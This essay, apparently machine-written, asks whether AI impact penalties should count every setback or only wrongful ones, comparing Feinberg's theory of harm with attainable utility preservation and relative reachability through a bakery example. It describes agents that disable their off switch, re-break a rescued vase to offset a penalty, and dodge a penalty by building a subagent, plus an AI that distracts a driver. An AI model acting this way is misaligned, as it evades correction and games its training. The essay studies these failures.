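# Should an AI impact penalty count every setback to people's interests, or only wrongful ones?

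## What is an impact penalty, and which two kinds of harm could it count?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward in proportion to some measure of the agent's effects, so that the agent does its task without causing large changes that nobody asked for. AI safety researchers took up the idea because a reward usually describes one task and very little else. What the penalty should measure is less settled. In ordinary speech, "harm" can mean either a loss to someone's interests or a loss that also wrongs the person who bears it, and legal philosophers separate the two. A shopkeeper whose customers switch to a cheaper competitor has suffered a loss, but has also been wronged if the customers left because the competitor set fire to the shop. An agent trained to avoid every loss would behave differently from one trained to avoid only wrongful losses,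 and it is not obvious which we should want to build.

### Rewards and what they leave out

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical score for its behaviour. Suppose a bakery uses a software agent to do its purchasing. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including how much flour is in the store, what the suppliers charge, which orders are outstanding and which accounts the agent can log into. An *action* is anything the agent can do in that state, such as placing an order or sending an email. Each action leads to a new state, and the agent then receives a *reward*, a single number that here might be the bakery's profit. A *policy* is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on under a given policy,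 usually with later rewards weighted a little less than earlier ones. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total.

A reward of this kind has an entry for the price of flour. It has none for the supplier's staff, the neighbours' sleep, the records on a shared server or the rival bakery down the road. If two plans bring in the same profit, training gives the agent no reason to pick the one that leaves these things alone, and if a plan that ruins one of them brings in a penny more, that plan scores higher. The designer can of course add an entry for the neighbours' sleep. But somebody has to think of each entry beforehand, and the expensive omissions tend to be the ones that nobody thought of. An impact penalty is an attempt to get round the list by charging for effects in general:

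R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · I(s, a)

Here R is the task reward for taking action a in state s, I is the measured impact of that action, and R′ is the reward the agent receives in training. λ (lambda) is the *penalty weight*, a number of zero or more that sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of impact. Suppose the bakery's agent can earn 120 by an action that makes a rival lose 100, and that I is the rival's loss. The agent then receives 70 if λ is 0.5 and 20 if λ is 1. If λ is 2, it receives −80 and does better to leave the rival alone. A weight of zero leaves the task reward unchanged. With a very large weight, the penalty exceeds the task reward for almost any action that registers as impact, so an agent that can avoid the penalty by doing nothing will mostly do nothing.

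An impact penalty is meant to discourage *side effects*, which are effects of an agent's action that its task did not call for. Even buying flour changes the world, because the mill has less of it afterwards, so a usable penalty has to let the agent do its task while discouraging other effects. The best-known penalties measure changes in what the agent itself could still reach or achieve, not what anyone gains or loses. To count harm to people, a penalty must measure harm, so its designer needs to know what harm is.

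### Damage, setback and wrong

The later literature keeps returning to the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of harm. In *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law Volume 1*, better known by its subtitle, *Harm to Others*, Feinberg (1984) set out to clarify the harm principle, the view that preventing harm to people other than the actor is a legitimate purpose of criminal law. Nearly everyone accepts some version of that principle, but how much it permits depends on what "harm" means. Feinberg found three uses of the word.

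One sense of harm applies to objects. If somebody breaks a window, people may say that the window has come to harm. Cohen (2018), defending Feinberg's approach in *Harm*, notes that Feinberg treated this as a derivative and extended use of the word. The breakage matters because it hurts the window's owner. An impact penalty on broken or irreversibly altered things tracks damage in this derivative sense, and it counts harm to people only as far as the damaged things matter to someone.

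Feinberg took the other two uses seriously. In the first, harm is a *setback*, which means that something thwarts or defeats a person's interest, whether or not anyone did wrong. In the second, to harm people is to *wrong* them, which means treating them unjustly by violating their rights. In *Harm to Self*, the third volume of the same work, Feinberg (1986) wrote that some setbacks violate no right, such as those to which the person consented, and that some wrongs do not set back the victim's interests. He thought the first kind fairly common and the second rare. Only setbacks that are also wrongs count as harm for the purposes of the harm principle.

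Feinberg wanted a narrow sense of harm because he was asking what the state may make criminal, and a loose definition would let the state punish boxers, business competitors and people who end love affairs. An impact penalty changes which actions score well in training rather than punishing anyone, and a software agent has no liberty of the kind Feinberg was trying to protect. His restriction to wrongful setbacks therefore does not automatically apply to impact penalties. It is still relevant, because the agent acts for someone. If a bakery's agent may never cause a rival to lose a customer, the bakery has lost a freedom that its owner would have had when doing the purchasing in person.

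Some researchers on the ethics of algorithms have adopted the overlap anyway. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 experts from industry and universities about the harms that statistical forecasts can do. It starts from Feinberg's three senses of harm and, for now, counts a person or a group, such as an organisation, as harmed when their interests are set back in an unjust or wrongful way. It leaves the definition of "unjust" and "wrong" in forecasting to future research, which is understandable in an exploratory study, but that is the harder half of the definition.

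### What an interest is

"Setback" is only as clear as "interest". In his earlier essay *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg explained an interest as a stake. A person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Feinberg admitted in a footnote that this is circular, since we would probably need to know what an interest is before we could know what gaining or losing is. He kept the word "stake" because it shows the connection between interests and risks.

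He then distinguished *welfare interests* from *ulterior interests*. Welfare interests are interests in things people need whatever their other aims, such as health and enough money to live on. Ulterior interests rest on a person's stable, long-range aims, valued at least partly for their own sake. His examples include producing a book, raising a family and building a dream house. A person has an interest in being healthy even if he does not care about his health, but he has a stake in finishing a book only because he wants to finish it.

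A designer can include health and basic income in a penalty without knowing anything about the particular people affected, but ulterior interests are much harder to cover in advance. For example, an agent clearing out a storeroom would need to know whose old notebooks are in a box, and what that person is trying to do, to recognize them as ten years of work.

Counting what people want, or what upsets them, would not solve the problem, because wants and interests can differ. A football fan with no bet on the match may desperately want his team to win, yet on Feinberg's account he usually has no stake in the result, and his disappointment is not a loss in the relevant sense. Conversely, Cohen imagines a man who blocks a pay rise that a colleague was about to receive unexpectedly. The colleague never learns of it, so he feels nothing, but he has still lost out. A penalty that relied on complaints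 would therefore count the fan's disappointment and miss the colleague's lost pay rise.

One action can also set back the interests of several people. Loving parents have a stake of their own in their child's well-being, so Feinberg held that whoever maims the child harms the parents too. A stranger who merely feels pity on seeing the accident has lost nothing of his own. On this view, a penalty that adds up setbacks over everyone affected should count the parents' loss as well as the child's, but not the stranger's pity.

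### When a setback is wrongful

A wrongful setback takes more than a loss and somebody to blame for it. Feinberg (1992), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, an essay of 1986 that he later reprinted, gave five conditions for saying that one person, A, harms another, B, in the sense that concerns the law. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, quotes them in full. In slightly plainer words:

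1. A acts, where acting includes omissions and extended sequences of activity.
2. A's conduct is faulty with respect to the risks it creates for B: A intends the bad consequences, or similar ones, or is reckless or negligent about them.
3. A has neither a justification nor an excuse.
4. A's action causes an adverse effect on B's self-interest.
5. A's action also violates B's right.

The fourth condition is the setback. Most of the others depend on facts that we couldn't learn by examining B's losses. Cohen illustrates the third condition with the case of Joe, who kills Nancy. This sounds like a clear case for the police until we learn that Nancy was trying to kill Joe. Her death is the same under both descriptions, but in the second Joe has a justification. Someone who offers an excuse instead concedes that the act was wrong but denies deserving blame for it, for example because they made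 a reasonable mistake.

Feinberg suspected that the fifth condition might be redundant once the third and fourth hold. If A has caused B a loss and has no defence, perhaps it follows that she violated one of B's rights. That seems doubtful in at least one sort of case. A trader who undercuts a rival out of pure spite may have no moral defence for his motive, but it is far from clear that the rival had a right to keep the customers. This matters to a designer because, if the fifth condition were redundant, a system that recognised indefensible losses would not need a separate account of who has a right to what.

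Perry objects that the list includes too much. He accepts that harming involves an action that adversely affects someone's interests, but argues that it does not require fault, the lack of an excuse or justification, or the violation of a right. Fault and rights may settle whether the person who caused the harm deserves blame or must pay compensation. His main evidence is strict liability, the legal doctrine under which people sometimes owe compensation for losses they caused without fault. If harm required fault by definition, opponents of strict liability could reject the doctrine without having to argue against it.

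Cohen, by contrast, reserves "harm" for wrongful setbacks and calls the rest "hurts". This dispute is partly about labels, and a penalty can subtract either quantity under any name. But Perry's example of strict liability has some force beyond the labels, because it shows that a legal system can make people bear the cost of a loss without condemning what they did. An impact penalty resembles that kind of liability at least as much as it resembles a verdict, and anyone who wants the penalty to count every setback can appeal to this resemblance.

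The five conditions also leave open what an "adverse effect" is adverse compared with. Feinberg added a sixth condition, that B's interest is in a worse state than it would have been in if A had not acted as she did. Perry prefers to ask whether B is worse off than he was before. In a 1927 Wisconsin case, two separately started fires joined and burned down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. By Feinberg's test, the person who lit one of the fires did not harm the owner, because the other fire would have destroyed the house anyway, but by Perry's test he did, because the owner was worse off than before. Designing an impact penalty involves the same choice of comparison, which engineers call the choice of *baseline*.

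Perry also rejects Feinberg's view that a person's various interests add up to one overall interest. In a case they both discuss, a taxi driver's negligence breaks a passenger's leg, and the passenger misses a flight that crashes and kills everyone on board. If the passenger's interests are added up, the passenger is much better off than if the driver had been careful. Feinberg tried to preserve the common-sense answer, that the driver harmed the passenger, by pointing out that the passenger was worse off until the crash. Perry replies, convincingly, that nothing in Feinberg's test limits it to that period. If interests are kept separate, the broken leg is still a setback to the passenger's health, and missing the flight does not cancel it. An impact penalty that offset each person's losses with their gains would not penalize the driver.

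### Loss without wrong, wrong without loss

Return to the bakery. Its purchasing agent can do one of four things, all invented, with the rival bakery's loss measured in money:

- (a) win the rival's customers through lower costs, so that the rival loses 100;
- (b) disable the rival's ordering account, so that the rival loses 100;
- (c) read the rival's private order book and do nothing with it, so that the rival loses 0;
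- (d) buy flour at the market price, so that the rival loses 0.

Only (b) and (c) violate a right of the rival's.

| | Violates the rival's right | Violates no right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival loses 100** | (b) disables the ordering account: a wrongful setback | (a) wins customers through lower costs: a setback only |
| **Rival loses 0** | (c) reads the private order book: a harmless wrong | (d) buys flour at the market price: neither |

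Action (b) meets all five of Feinberg's conditions, unless there is some unusual justification for it. Action (a) may well meet the second condition as far as intention goes, since a bakery that cuts its costs to take a competitor's trade intends the competitor to lose that trade. But (a) is not wrongful, because the rival has no right to the customers, and that would be true even if the agent's records showed a plan to take every one of them.

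*The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, a philosophical paper that defines an injury as the breach of a duty that the victim has a right to have performed, uses almost the same case to explain why the rival has no such right. An entrepreneur loses her business when a competitor undercuts her. Her interest in providing for herself and her family is important. But the competitor has the same interest, plus an interest in acting autonomously that the paper ranks even higher, so her interest cannot put the competitor under a duty not to compete. The ranking is open to dispute, and it is a moral judgement about two parties' interests that cannot be inferred from the size of her loss.

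The same paper describes other ways a person can lose something without suffering an injury. The loss may be trivial, as when someone in a hurry bumps into a stranger on the street. The interest may be one that no right could protect, such as the vital interest people have in love, which nobody can demand as a right. The person may have waived the right, as boxers do when they step into the ring. Or the agent may have been unable to avoid the damage, because someone pushed her out of a window and she landed on a passer-by, or because no one could reasonably have foreseen that a shout in the Alps would start an avalanche. Cohen also quotes Feinberg's example of a person so frail that a sneeze could knock him over. His fall would be a real setback, but it would be absurd to say that the sneezer wronged him. So a system that sorts setbacks into the two columns of the table needs information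 about weight, consent, control and foresight, and which of these is decisive will vary from case to case.

The cell that holds (c) is more contested, since some philosophers deny that anything belongs there. Cohen discusses trespass that leaves the property as it was. He argues that the owner has an interest in controlling who enters, and that the intruder sets that interest back even if he disturbs nothing, so "harmless trespass" is a contradiction in terms. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* reaches a similar result. If the owner has an interest in exclusive control, the trespass damages it, and if she has no such interest, she has no right against harmless trespass. The standard objection, which Cohen attributes to the legal theorists A. P. Simester and Andrew von Hirsch, is that this argument erases the difference between harms and wrongs, because anyone can be said to have an interest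 in not being wronged. Cohen answers that the owner's interest is in nobody entering without her consent, whether or not the entry is wrongful. For example, a neighbour who breaks in to save the owner's dog from a fire sets back that interest without wronging her.

Cohen's answer shows that an interest in control can suffer a setback without any wrong, so the interest is not the same as the right. Applied to the order book, it implies that the rival has lost some control over its information even though its takings are the same. But the table counts only monetary loss, which is 0 for (c). To move (c) into the upper row, a designer would have to assign a monetary value to control itself, and the rival's accounts contain no figure on which to base one.

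Suppose competing (a) and sabotage (b) each earn the bakery 120. If the impact term I is the rival's loss, the penalised reward is 120 − 100λ for both, so no weight λ gives the agent a reason to prefer competing to sabotage. If I counts only wrongful setbacks, (a) keeps its full 120, while any weight above 1.2 makes the penalised reward for (b) negative. Action (c) incurs no penalty in either version, however large λ is.

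## What do attainable-utility and reachability penalties measure?

*Relative reachability* and *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the two best-known impact penalties, compare what the agent could still bring about after acting with what it could have brought about otherwise. Neither contains anything like the rival's loss, which the bakery calculation used as its impact term. A training program can calculate an agent's own options without any information about anyone's interests.

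### How AUP builds its penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that designers will get the reward wrong at first and correct it later. Their example is a robot assistant in a factory. If a faulty reward sends the robot to the wrong place, the designers can rewrite the reward and the mistake does little harm. If the robot breaks an expensive machine on the way, rewriting the reward won't fix the problem, because even a robot with the correct reward can't make widgets on a broken machine. The robot should therefore protect its ability to do well under the correct reward, even though nobody has written that reward yet. They suspected that this ability rises and falls with the ability to do well under many other rewards. Spilt paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor.

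So the designer supplies some *auxiliary rewards*, R₁, R₂ and so on, which are extra scoring rules that the agent is not trying to maximise. They can be random. For each one the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a), which is the total reward it could collect under Rᵢ, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s and from then on did whatever Rᵢ rewards most. This is the *attainable utility* of goal i, or how much of that goal the agent could still achieve. The agent also needs an action that amounts to doing nothing, written ∅. The penalty adds up how far an action moves each attainable utility from where doing nothing would have left it:

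PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The vertical bars drop the sign, so a rise of 4 and a fall of 4 both add 4 to the sum.

The sum still depends on arbitrary units, since doubling every auxiliary reward would double it. AUP removes most of this dependence by dividing by the total that the agent could attain after doing nothing (which works if the auxiliary rewards are positive):

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

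The agent then trains on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

This is the general formula for a penalised reward, with the ratio as the impact term. Turner and his co-authors suggest loosely interpreting the weight λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be wrong. The scaling also gives λ a natural upper limit of 1 in their test worlds. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then get no more of any auxiliary reward, so all the auxiliary values drop to zero and the ratio is exactly 1. The agent therefore receives 1 − λ for finishing its task, so it never finishes if λ is above 1.

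### Relative reachability

The older of the two measures does without auxiliary rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with how easily an agent can get from one state of the world, x, to another, y:

Reach(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the state, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is exactly 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and reachability is the probability that the agent ever reaches the state.

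One could use this to penalise an agent according to how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. The trouble is that any irreversible action then costs the maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase might as well break a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over every state in the world:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(Reach(s′; y) − Reach(s; y), 0)

In this formula, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states. Suppose γ is 1 and the world consists of two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four possible states. From the state with both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, and the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses access to three states, and the penalty is 0.75.

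AUP would be much the same as relative reachability if it had one auxiliary reward for each state, giving 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and counted only decreases. Neither formula distinguishes the effects a task requires from other effects. Krakovna and colleagues leave that to the penalty weight, so a side effect is one whose weighted penalty outweighs the task reward gained by causing it. An agent that walks through a vase saves only a little time, while an agent that breaks eggs can make an omelette it couldn't have made otherwise. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the benefit of breaking the vase but not the benefit of breaking the eggs.

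### Baselines and the vase on the conveyor belt

Both measures compare the agent's position with a baseline. The obvious choice is the *starting-state baseline*, the world as it was when the agent started work, but it can penalise the agent for changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person who will eat it. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can never again reach a state in which the sushi is whole, so the penalty goes up. The agent therefore does better to take the dish off the belt, which sets back the person's interests by depriving them of a meal. In tests scaled so that 1 was the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, agents with this baseline scored 0 under both relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

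The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere, but this baseline creates a different problem. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step that the rescued vase stays intact. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which ends the penalty. This is *offsetting*, or undoing a good effect to remove the penalty for it. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents using discounted relative reachability with this baseline did this and scored 0, against 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. Offsetting did not occur when the measure ignored distance and counted only decreases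 in reachability, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty under those settings.

AUP uses a *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing from the agent's current state. The agent is penalized once, for lifting the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so leaving it alone adds no penalty.

A comparison over one step can miss effects that take longer. If an agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it falls, the fall is part of what would happen anyway. Turner and colleagues give a starker example with an off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is running, and somebody will shut the agent down in two steps unless it disables the switch. Disabling the switch immediately looks barely different from waiting one step,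 because the agent could still disable it then. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actually being off would give 250. The remedy is a *rollout*, in which the agent predicts what happens if it acts and then does nothing for several steps, and compares this with doing nothing throughout.

Rollouts don't help when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any moment would cause a crash. Measured against that crash, spilling coffee on the passengers has no impact. They suggest that following the road would be a better baseline, but add that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the task. It is also hard to define without some view of what the driver owes the passengers.

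### Why a gain costs as much as a loss

In its standard form, relative reachability counts only decreases in the reachability of states, because of the max(…, 0) in its formula, whereas AUP counts changes in attainable utility in either direction. This makes AUP an odd measure of harm, because its penalty doesn't distinguish losses from gains.

The reason is again the off switch. Designers can correct a faulty reward only if the agent lets them. When the agent is about to be shut down, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch *raises* nearly all of its auxiliary values. A penalty on decreases alone would let the agent do this without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this effect with the inaction baseline. Agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, while agents penalized for changes in both directions did not. They also noted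 that penalizing increases can discourage desirable changes.

AUP penalises gains so that the agent stays under control. That is a sensible aim, but it has nothing to do with whether anyone suffered a loss.

### The gridworld tests

*Conservative Agency* (2019) tested agents in five *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Each board had one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, bumping into a person pacing up and down, disabling the agent's own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. The agent observed a reward of 1 for completing the task. The experimenters kept a separate score, hidden from the agent, that subtracted 2 for the side effect.

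The standard set-up used 30 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67, and the auxiliary values came from 6,000 practice episodes. The main version of AUP also had a perfect model of its board and planned nine steps ahead. Turner and colleagues compared it with relative reachability, an agent with no penalty, and versions of AUP that each changed one design choice.

| | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
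|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model or rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

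The failures are the ones we would expect from the arguments about baselines and signs. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only decreases, and it failed on the vase and the off switch. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their choices of baseline and sign, so the table is better evidence for those choices than for auxiliary rewards themselves. More surprisingly, the penalty needed little information. On the crate board, five random auxiliary rewards were enough, although none had anything to do with crates.

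The test with the person bears most directly on harm. The person vanished from the board on contact, and the agent learned to walk round them for the same reason that it learned to walk round the crate. Random auxiliary rewards assign different values to different arrangements of the board, and a vanished person, like a stuck crate, puts many arrangements out of reach. The formula would have worked the same way for any object that vanished on contact.

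### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a much larger test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. A small disturbance can therefore spread a long way. The agent earned reward for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The grid also contained fragile green patterns, which did not affect the reward. To score side effects, the experimenters compared the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the world had evolved naturally. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

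A board with billions of states is too big for the original random rewards, so the auxiliary reward had to be one that a network could learn. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a small neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. This number, which had no assigned meaning, was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of it was attainable, then the remaining 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty applied, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent learned from the task reward alone, using the same standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO).

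| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, easy levels | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, but they are less stable than the first row suggests. In a separate sweep over randomly generated versions of the easy levels, the agent with default settings still caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, and the paper's appendix notes that performance depended on which levels were generated. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked worse than using one. Turner and colleagues had expected the opposite from their gridworld results, and they did not claim to know why.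 The agent stopped moving when λ rose much above 0.5.

They also tested a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its initial state. It protected the green cells better than AUP on two of the static tasks, but the agent earned less reward. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent usually earned none and wandered erratically. AUP has an advantage here because it only lightly penalizes changes the agent can easily reverse, such as moving a crate it could move back.

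### What has become of the method

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the gridworld and SafeLife results as evidence that AUP makes agents conservative, and formalizes the problem of avoiding side effects. Turner opens by saying that we do not know how to align a very intelligent agent with human interests, and treats limiting impact as something to try while we lack a full solution.

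By then Turner had revised the formula with more capable agents in mind. In a version from 2020, the only auxiliary reward is the task reward itself, and the agent is penalized only for *increases* in its ability to earn it. Relative reachability does the reverse and penalizes only decreases, so the revised penalty is even less like a measure of setbacks. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on low-impact AI, found a loophole. The agent could build a second agent that pursues the goal while restraining the first, so the first agent's measured abilities would hardly change. Turner largely accepted the objection.

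*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the idea beyond gridworlds. It keeps the summed absolute difference from a cautious baseline action but replaces the original auxiliary Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions, which are easier to obtain for language models.

### What the bakery's agent would pay

Suppose the bakery's purchasing agent has two auxiliary rewards, one for loaves sold and one for tidy shelves in the storeroom. (The values are again invented.) If the agent does nothing, it could attain 10 under each, so SCALE is 20. The four actions compare as follows:

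| Action | Auxiliary values | Summed change | Scaled penalty | Rival's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) win customers through lower costs | (14, 10) | 4 | 0.2 | 100 |
| (b) disable the rival's ordering account | (14, 10) | 4 | 0.2 | 100 |
| (c) read the rival's private order book | (12, 10) | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (d) buy flour at the market price | (10, 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Competition and sabotage receive the same penalty because each leaves the bakery able to sell more bread. If both earn 120 and λ is 100, the agent receives 100 either way, and changing λ would not separate them. The penalties measure the agent's gains rather than the rival's losses. In (a) and (b), the agent gains as the rival loses because the two bakeries compete for the same customers. In (c), the gain and the loss are not linked in this way. The agent is penalized 0.1 for reading the order book because the information is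 useful to it. If the order book turned out to be useless, the penalty would be 0, although the intrusion would be the same. Under a decrease-only rule, all four penalties would be 0, since nothing the agent does here makes it less able to do anything.

A defender of AUP could reply, and be partly right, that sabotage would show up with more than two auxiliary rewards. For example, a third reward could be given when the rival's ordering account is working, with a value of 10 if the agent does nothing. Competing leaves that value at 10, so the scaled penalty for (a) is 4/30, or about 0.13. If the agent disables the account and cannot restore it, the value drops to 0, and the penalty for (b) is 14/30, or about 0.47. Relative reachability could also separate the two, because states with a working account would be unreachable after (b).

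But the penalty distinguishes competition from sabotage only by whether the effect is permanent. If the agent won the customers by tying them into contracts that it could not undo, a reward for the rival's sales would also fall to 0, and competition would score as badly as sabotage. And the designer would have had to think of the rival's account, when AUP was supposed to make it unnecessary to list such things in advance.

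### Turner's theory of impact

Turner has also proposed a theory of what impact *is*, which is much closer to Feinberg's idea of a setback than the formula is. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), which he posted on the discussion forum LessWrong under his user name, argues against measuring impact by how much the physical world has changed. If something rearranged a group of stars so remote that nobody could ever reach them, the change would be enormous but would make no difference to us. He thinks impact happens to agents, and that an event is a big deal for a person when it changes how well that person can get what they want.

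This resembles Feinberg's account in some of its details too. Turner distinguishes events that matter to almost any agent, whatever its goals, from events that matter only to agents who want particular things. Losing all one's money is an event of the first kind, and losing the ten years of notebooks in the storeroom would be one of the second. Feinberg distinguishes welfare interests from ulterior interests in nearly the same way. Impact in Turner's sense can be good or bad, so a setback would correspond only to bad impact.

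The two accounts disagree about some cases. The football fan with no money on the match wants his team to win, so its defeat has an impact on him in Turner's sense, but Feinberg would say he had no stake in the result. The colleague whose pay rise somebody secretly blocked is harder to classify. Turner is explaining why things *feel* like a big deal, which depends on what people believe they can get, and the colleague believes nothing has changed.

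A designer has to specify whether an agent should preserve what people can actually attain or what they expect to attain. In the discussion under the post, the commenter johnswentworth raised this question and pointed out that the second option would reward deceit. Turner agreed and gave a more extreme example, in which a clever AI sees that a person is about to realise they are driving off a cliff. The realisation would lower the person's estimate of their prospects, so the AI distracts them. If the theory is to serve as an account of setbacks, it has to be about what people can actually attain, whether or not they know it.

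### From the agent's abilities to other people's

Even in that form the theory does not justify the formula, because it concerns people's abilities, while AUP measures the agent's. Turner clearly distinguished the two. When another commenter, riceissa, objected that an agent would need a detailed understanding of human values to know what has an impact on us, Turner replied that the theory was descriptive and not yet a guide to what anyone should build. Measuring effects on people directly looked hard, so he preferred to look for a design that had no incentive to harm them. AUP was meant to be such a design, with the agent's attainable utilities standing in for ours.

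*Conservative Agency* defends the stand-in by arguing that attainable utilities move together. An action that ruins the agent's ability to achieve many random goals will probably also ruin its ability to achieve the goal its designers intended. The gridworlds support this, but only in cases where the thing at risk was on the same small board as the agent, often on its route. The SafeLife paper acknowledges that an agent may have effects further away that its auxiliary values do not reflect. For example, the bakery's agent could keep the whole street awake by running a mixer at three in the morning without becoming any better or worse at selling bread or tidying shelves.

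Turner also argues that the penalty removes a motive for harm. An agent with a badly chosen goal has a reason to hurt people mainly when this would leave it better able to pursue that goal, for instance because it could take their resources or stop them from switching it off. Penalizing the agent for gaining power removes most of that reason. People then keep their abilities even though the agent knows nothing about what they want and the penalty never measures harm. This argument has some force for takeovers, provided that loopholes like Armstrong's can be closed. It is much weaker for ordinary losses. Nobody gains power from the noise of a mixer, so there is no motive to remove. Where a gain in power does come with someone else's loss, as in (a) and (b), the penalty is as large for honest competition as for sabotage. It would be just as large for a new oven that let the bakery sell more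 bread without making anyone worse off.

Adding an auxiliary reward for the rival's interests would not close the gap either. Suppose this reward gives 1 for every hour the rival's ordering account works, with a discount factor of 0.996. If the agent does nothing, it could attain 250. If it disables the account but keeps the password, so that it could restore access within the hour, its attainable value drops to about 249, and the scaled penalty for this reward alone is 0.004. In the next hour, doing nothing would leave the account disabled, so under the stepwise baseline, leaving it disabled adds no penalty. Rollouts don't change this, because the agent still has the password at the end of the rollout. After a month, the rival has been unable to order flour the whole time, but the total penalty is still 0.004 because it measures only the change in the agent's own ability to get the account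 working.

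## Can a penalty count other people's losses directly?

A lockout that barely changes the prospects of the bakery's agent can still leave the rival without flour for a week. To count that loss, a penalty has to compare how the rival is doing with how the rival would have done without the lockout. On the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm, an action harms somebody if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, if nobody had performed it. Feinberg's sixth condition uses the same comparison.

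### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They begin with a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, so an agent that looked only at recovery would have no reason to prefer either. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because anyone who dies after it would have died anyway, while some of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it.

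To measure the difference, we need to know what would have happened to the same patient under a *default action*, written ā, which in this case is giving no treatment. (Choosing the default is a problem of its own.) Suppose the agent takes action a for a person in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. If U is that person's utility, the *counterfactual harm* is

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

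Here y* is an outcome the person might have had under the default, and P is its probability given what actually happened. If the person would have done worse under the default, the max sets the harm to 0 instead of a negative number. The expected harm of an action is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

With a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that a patient dies with it and would have lived without it. For treatment 1 this is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. The agent then maximises the *harm-penalised utility*:

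V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y)

This is the familiar penalised reward, with harm as the impact term. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 on average and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

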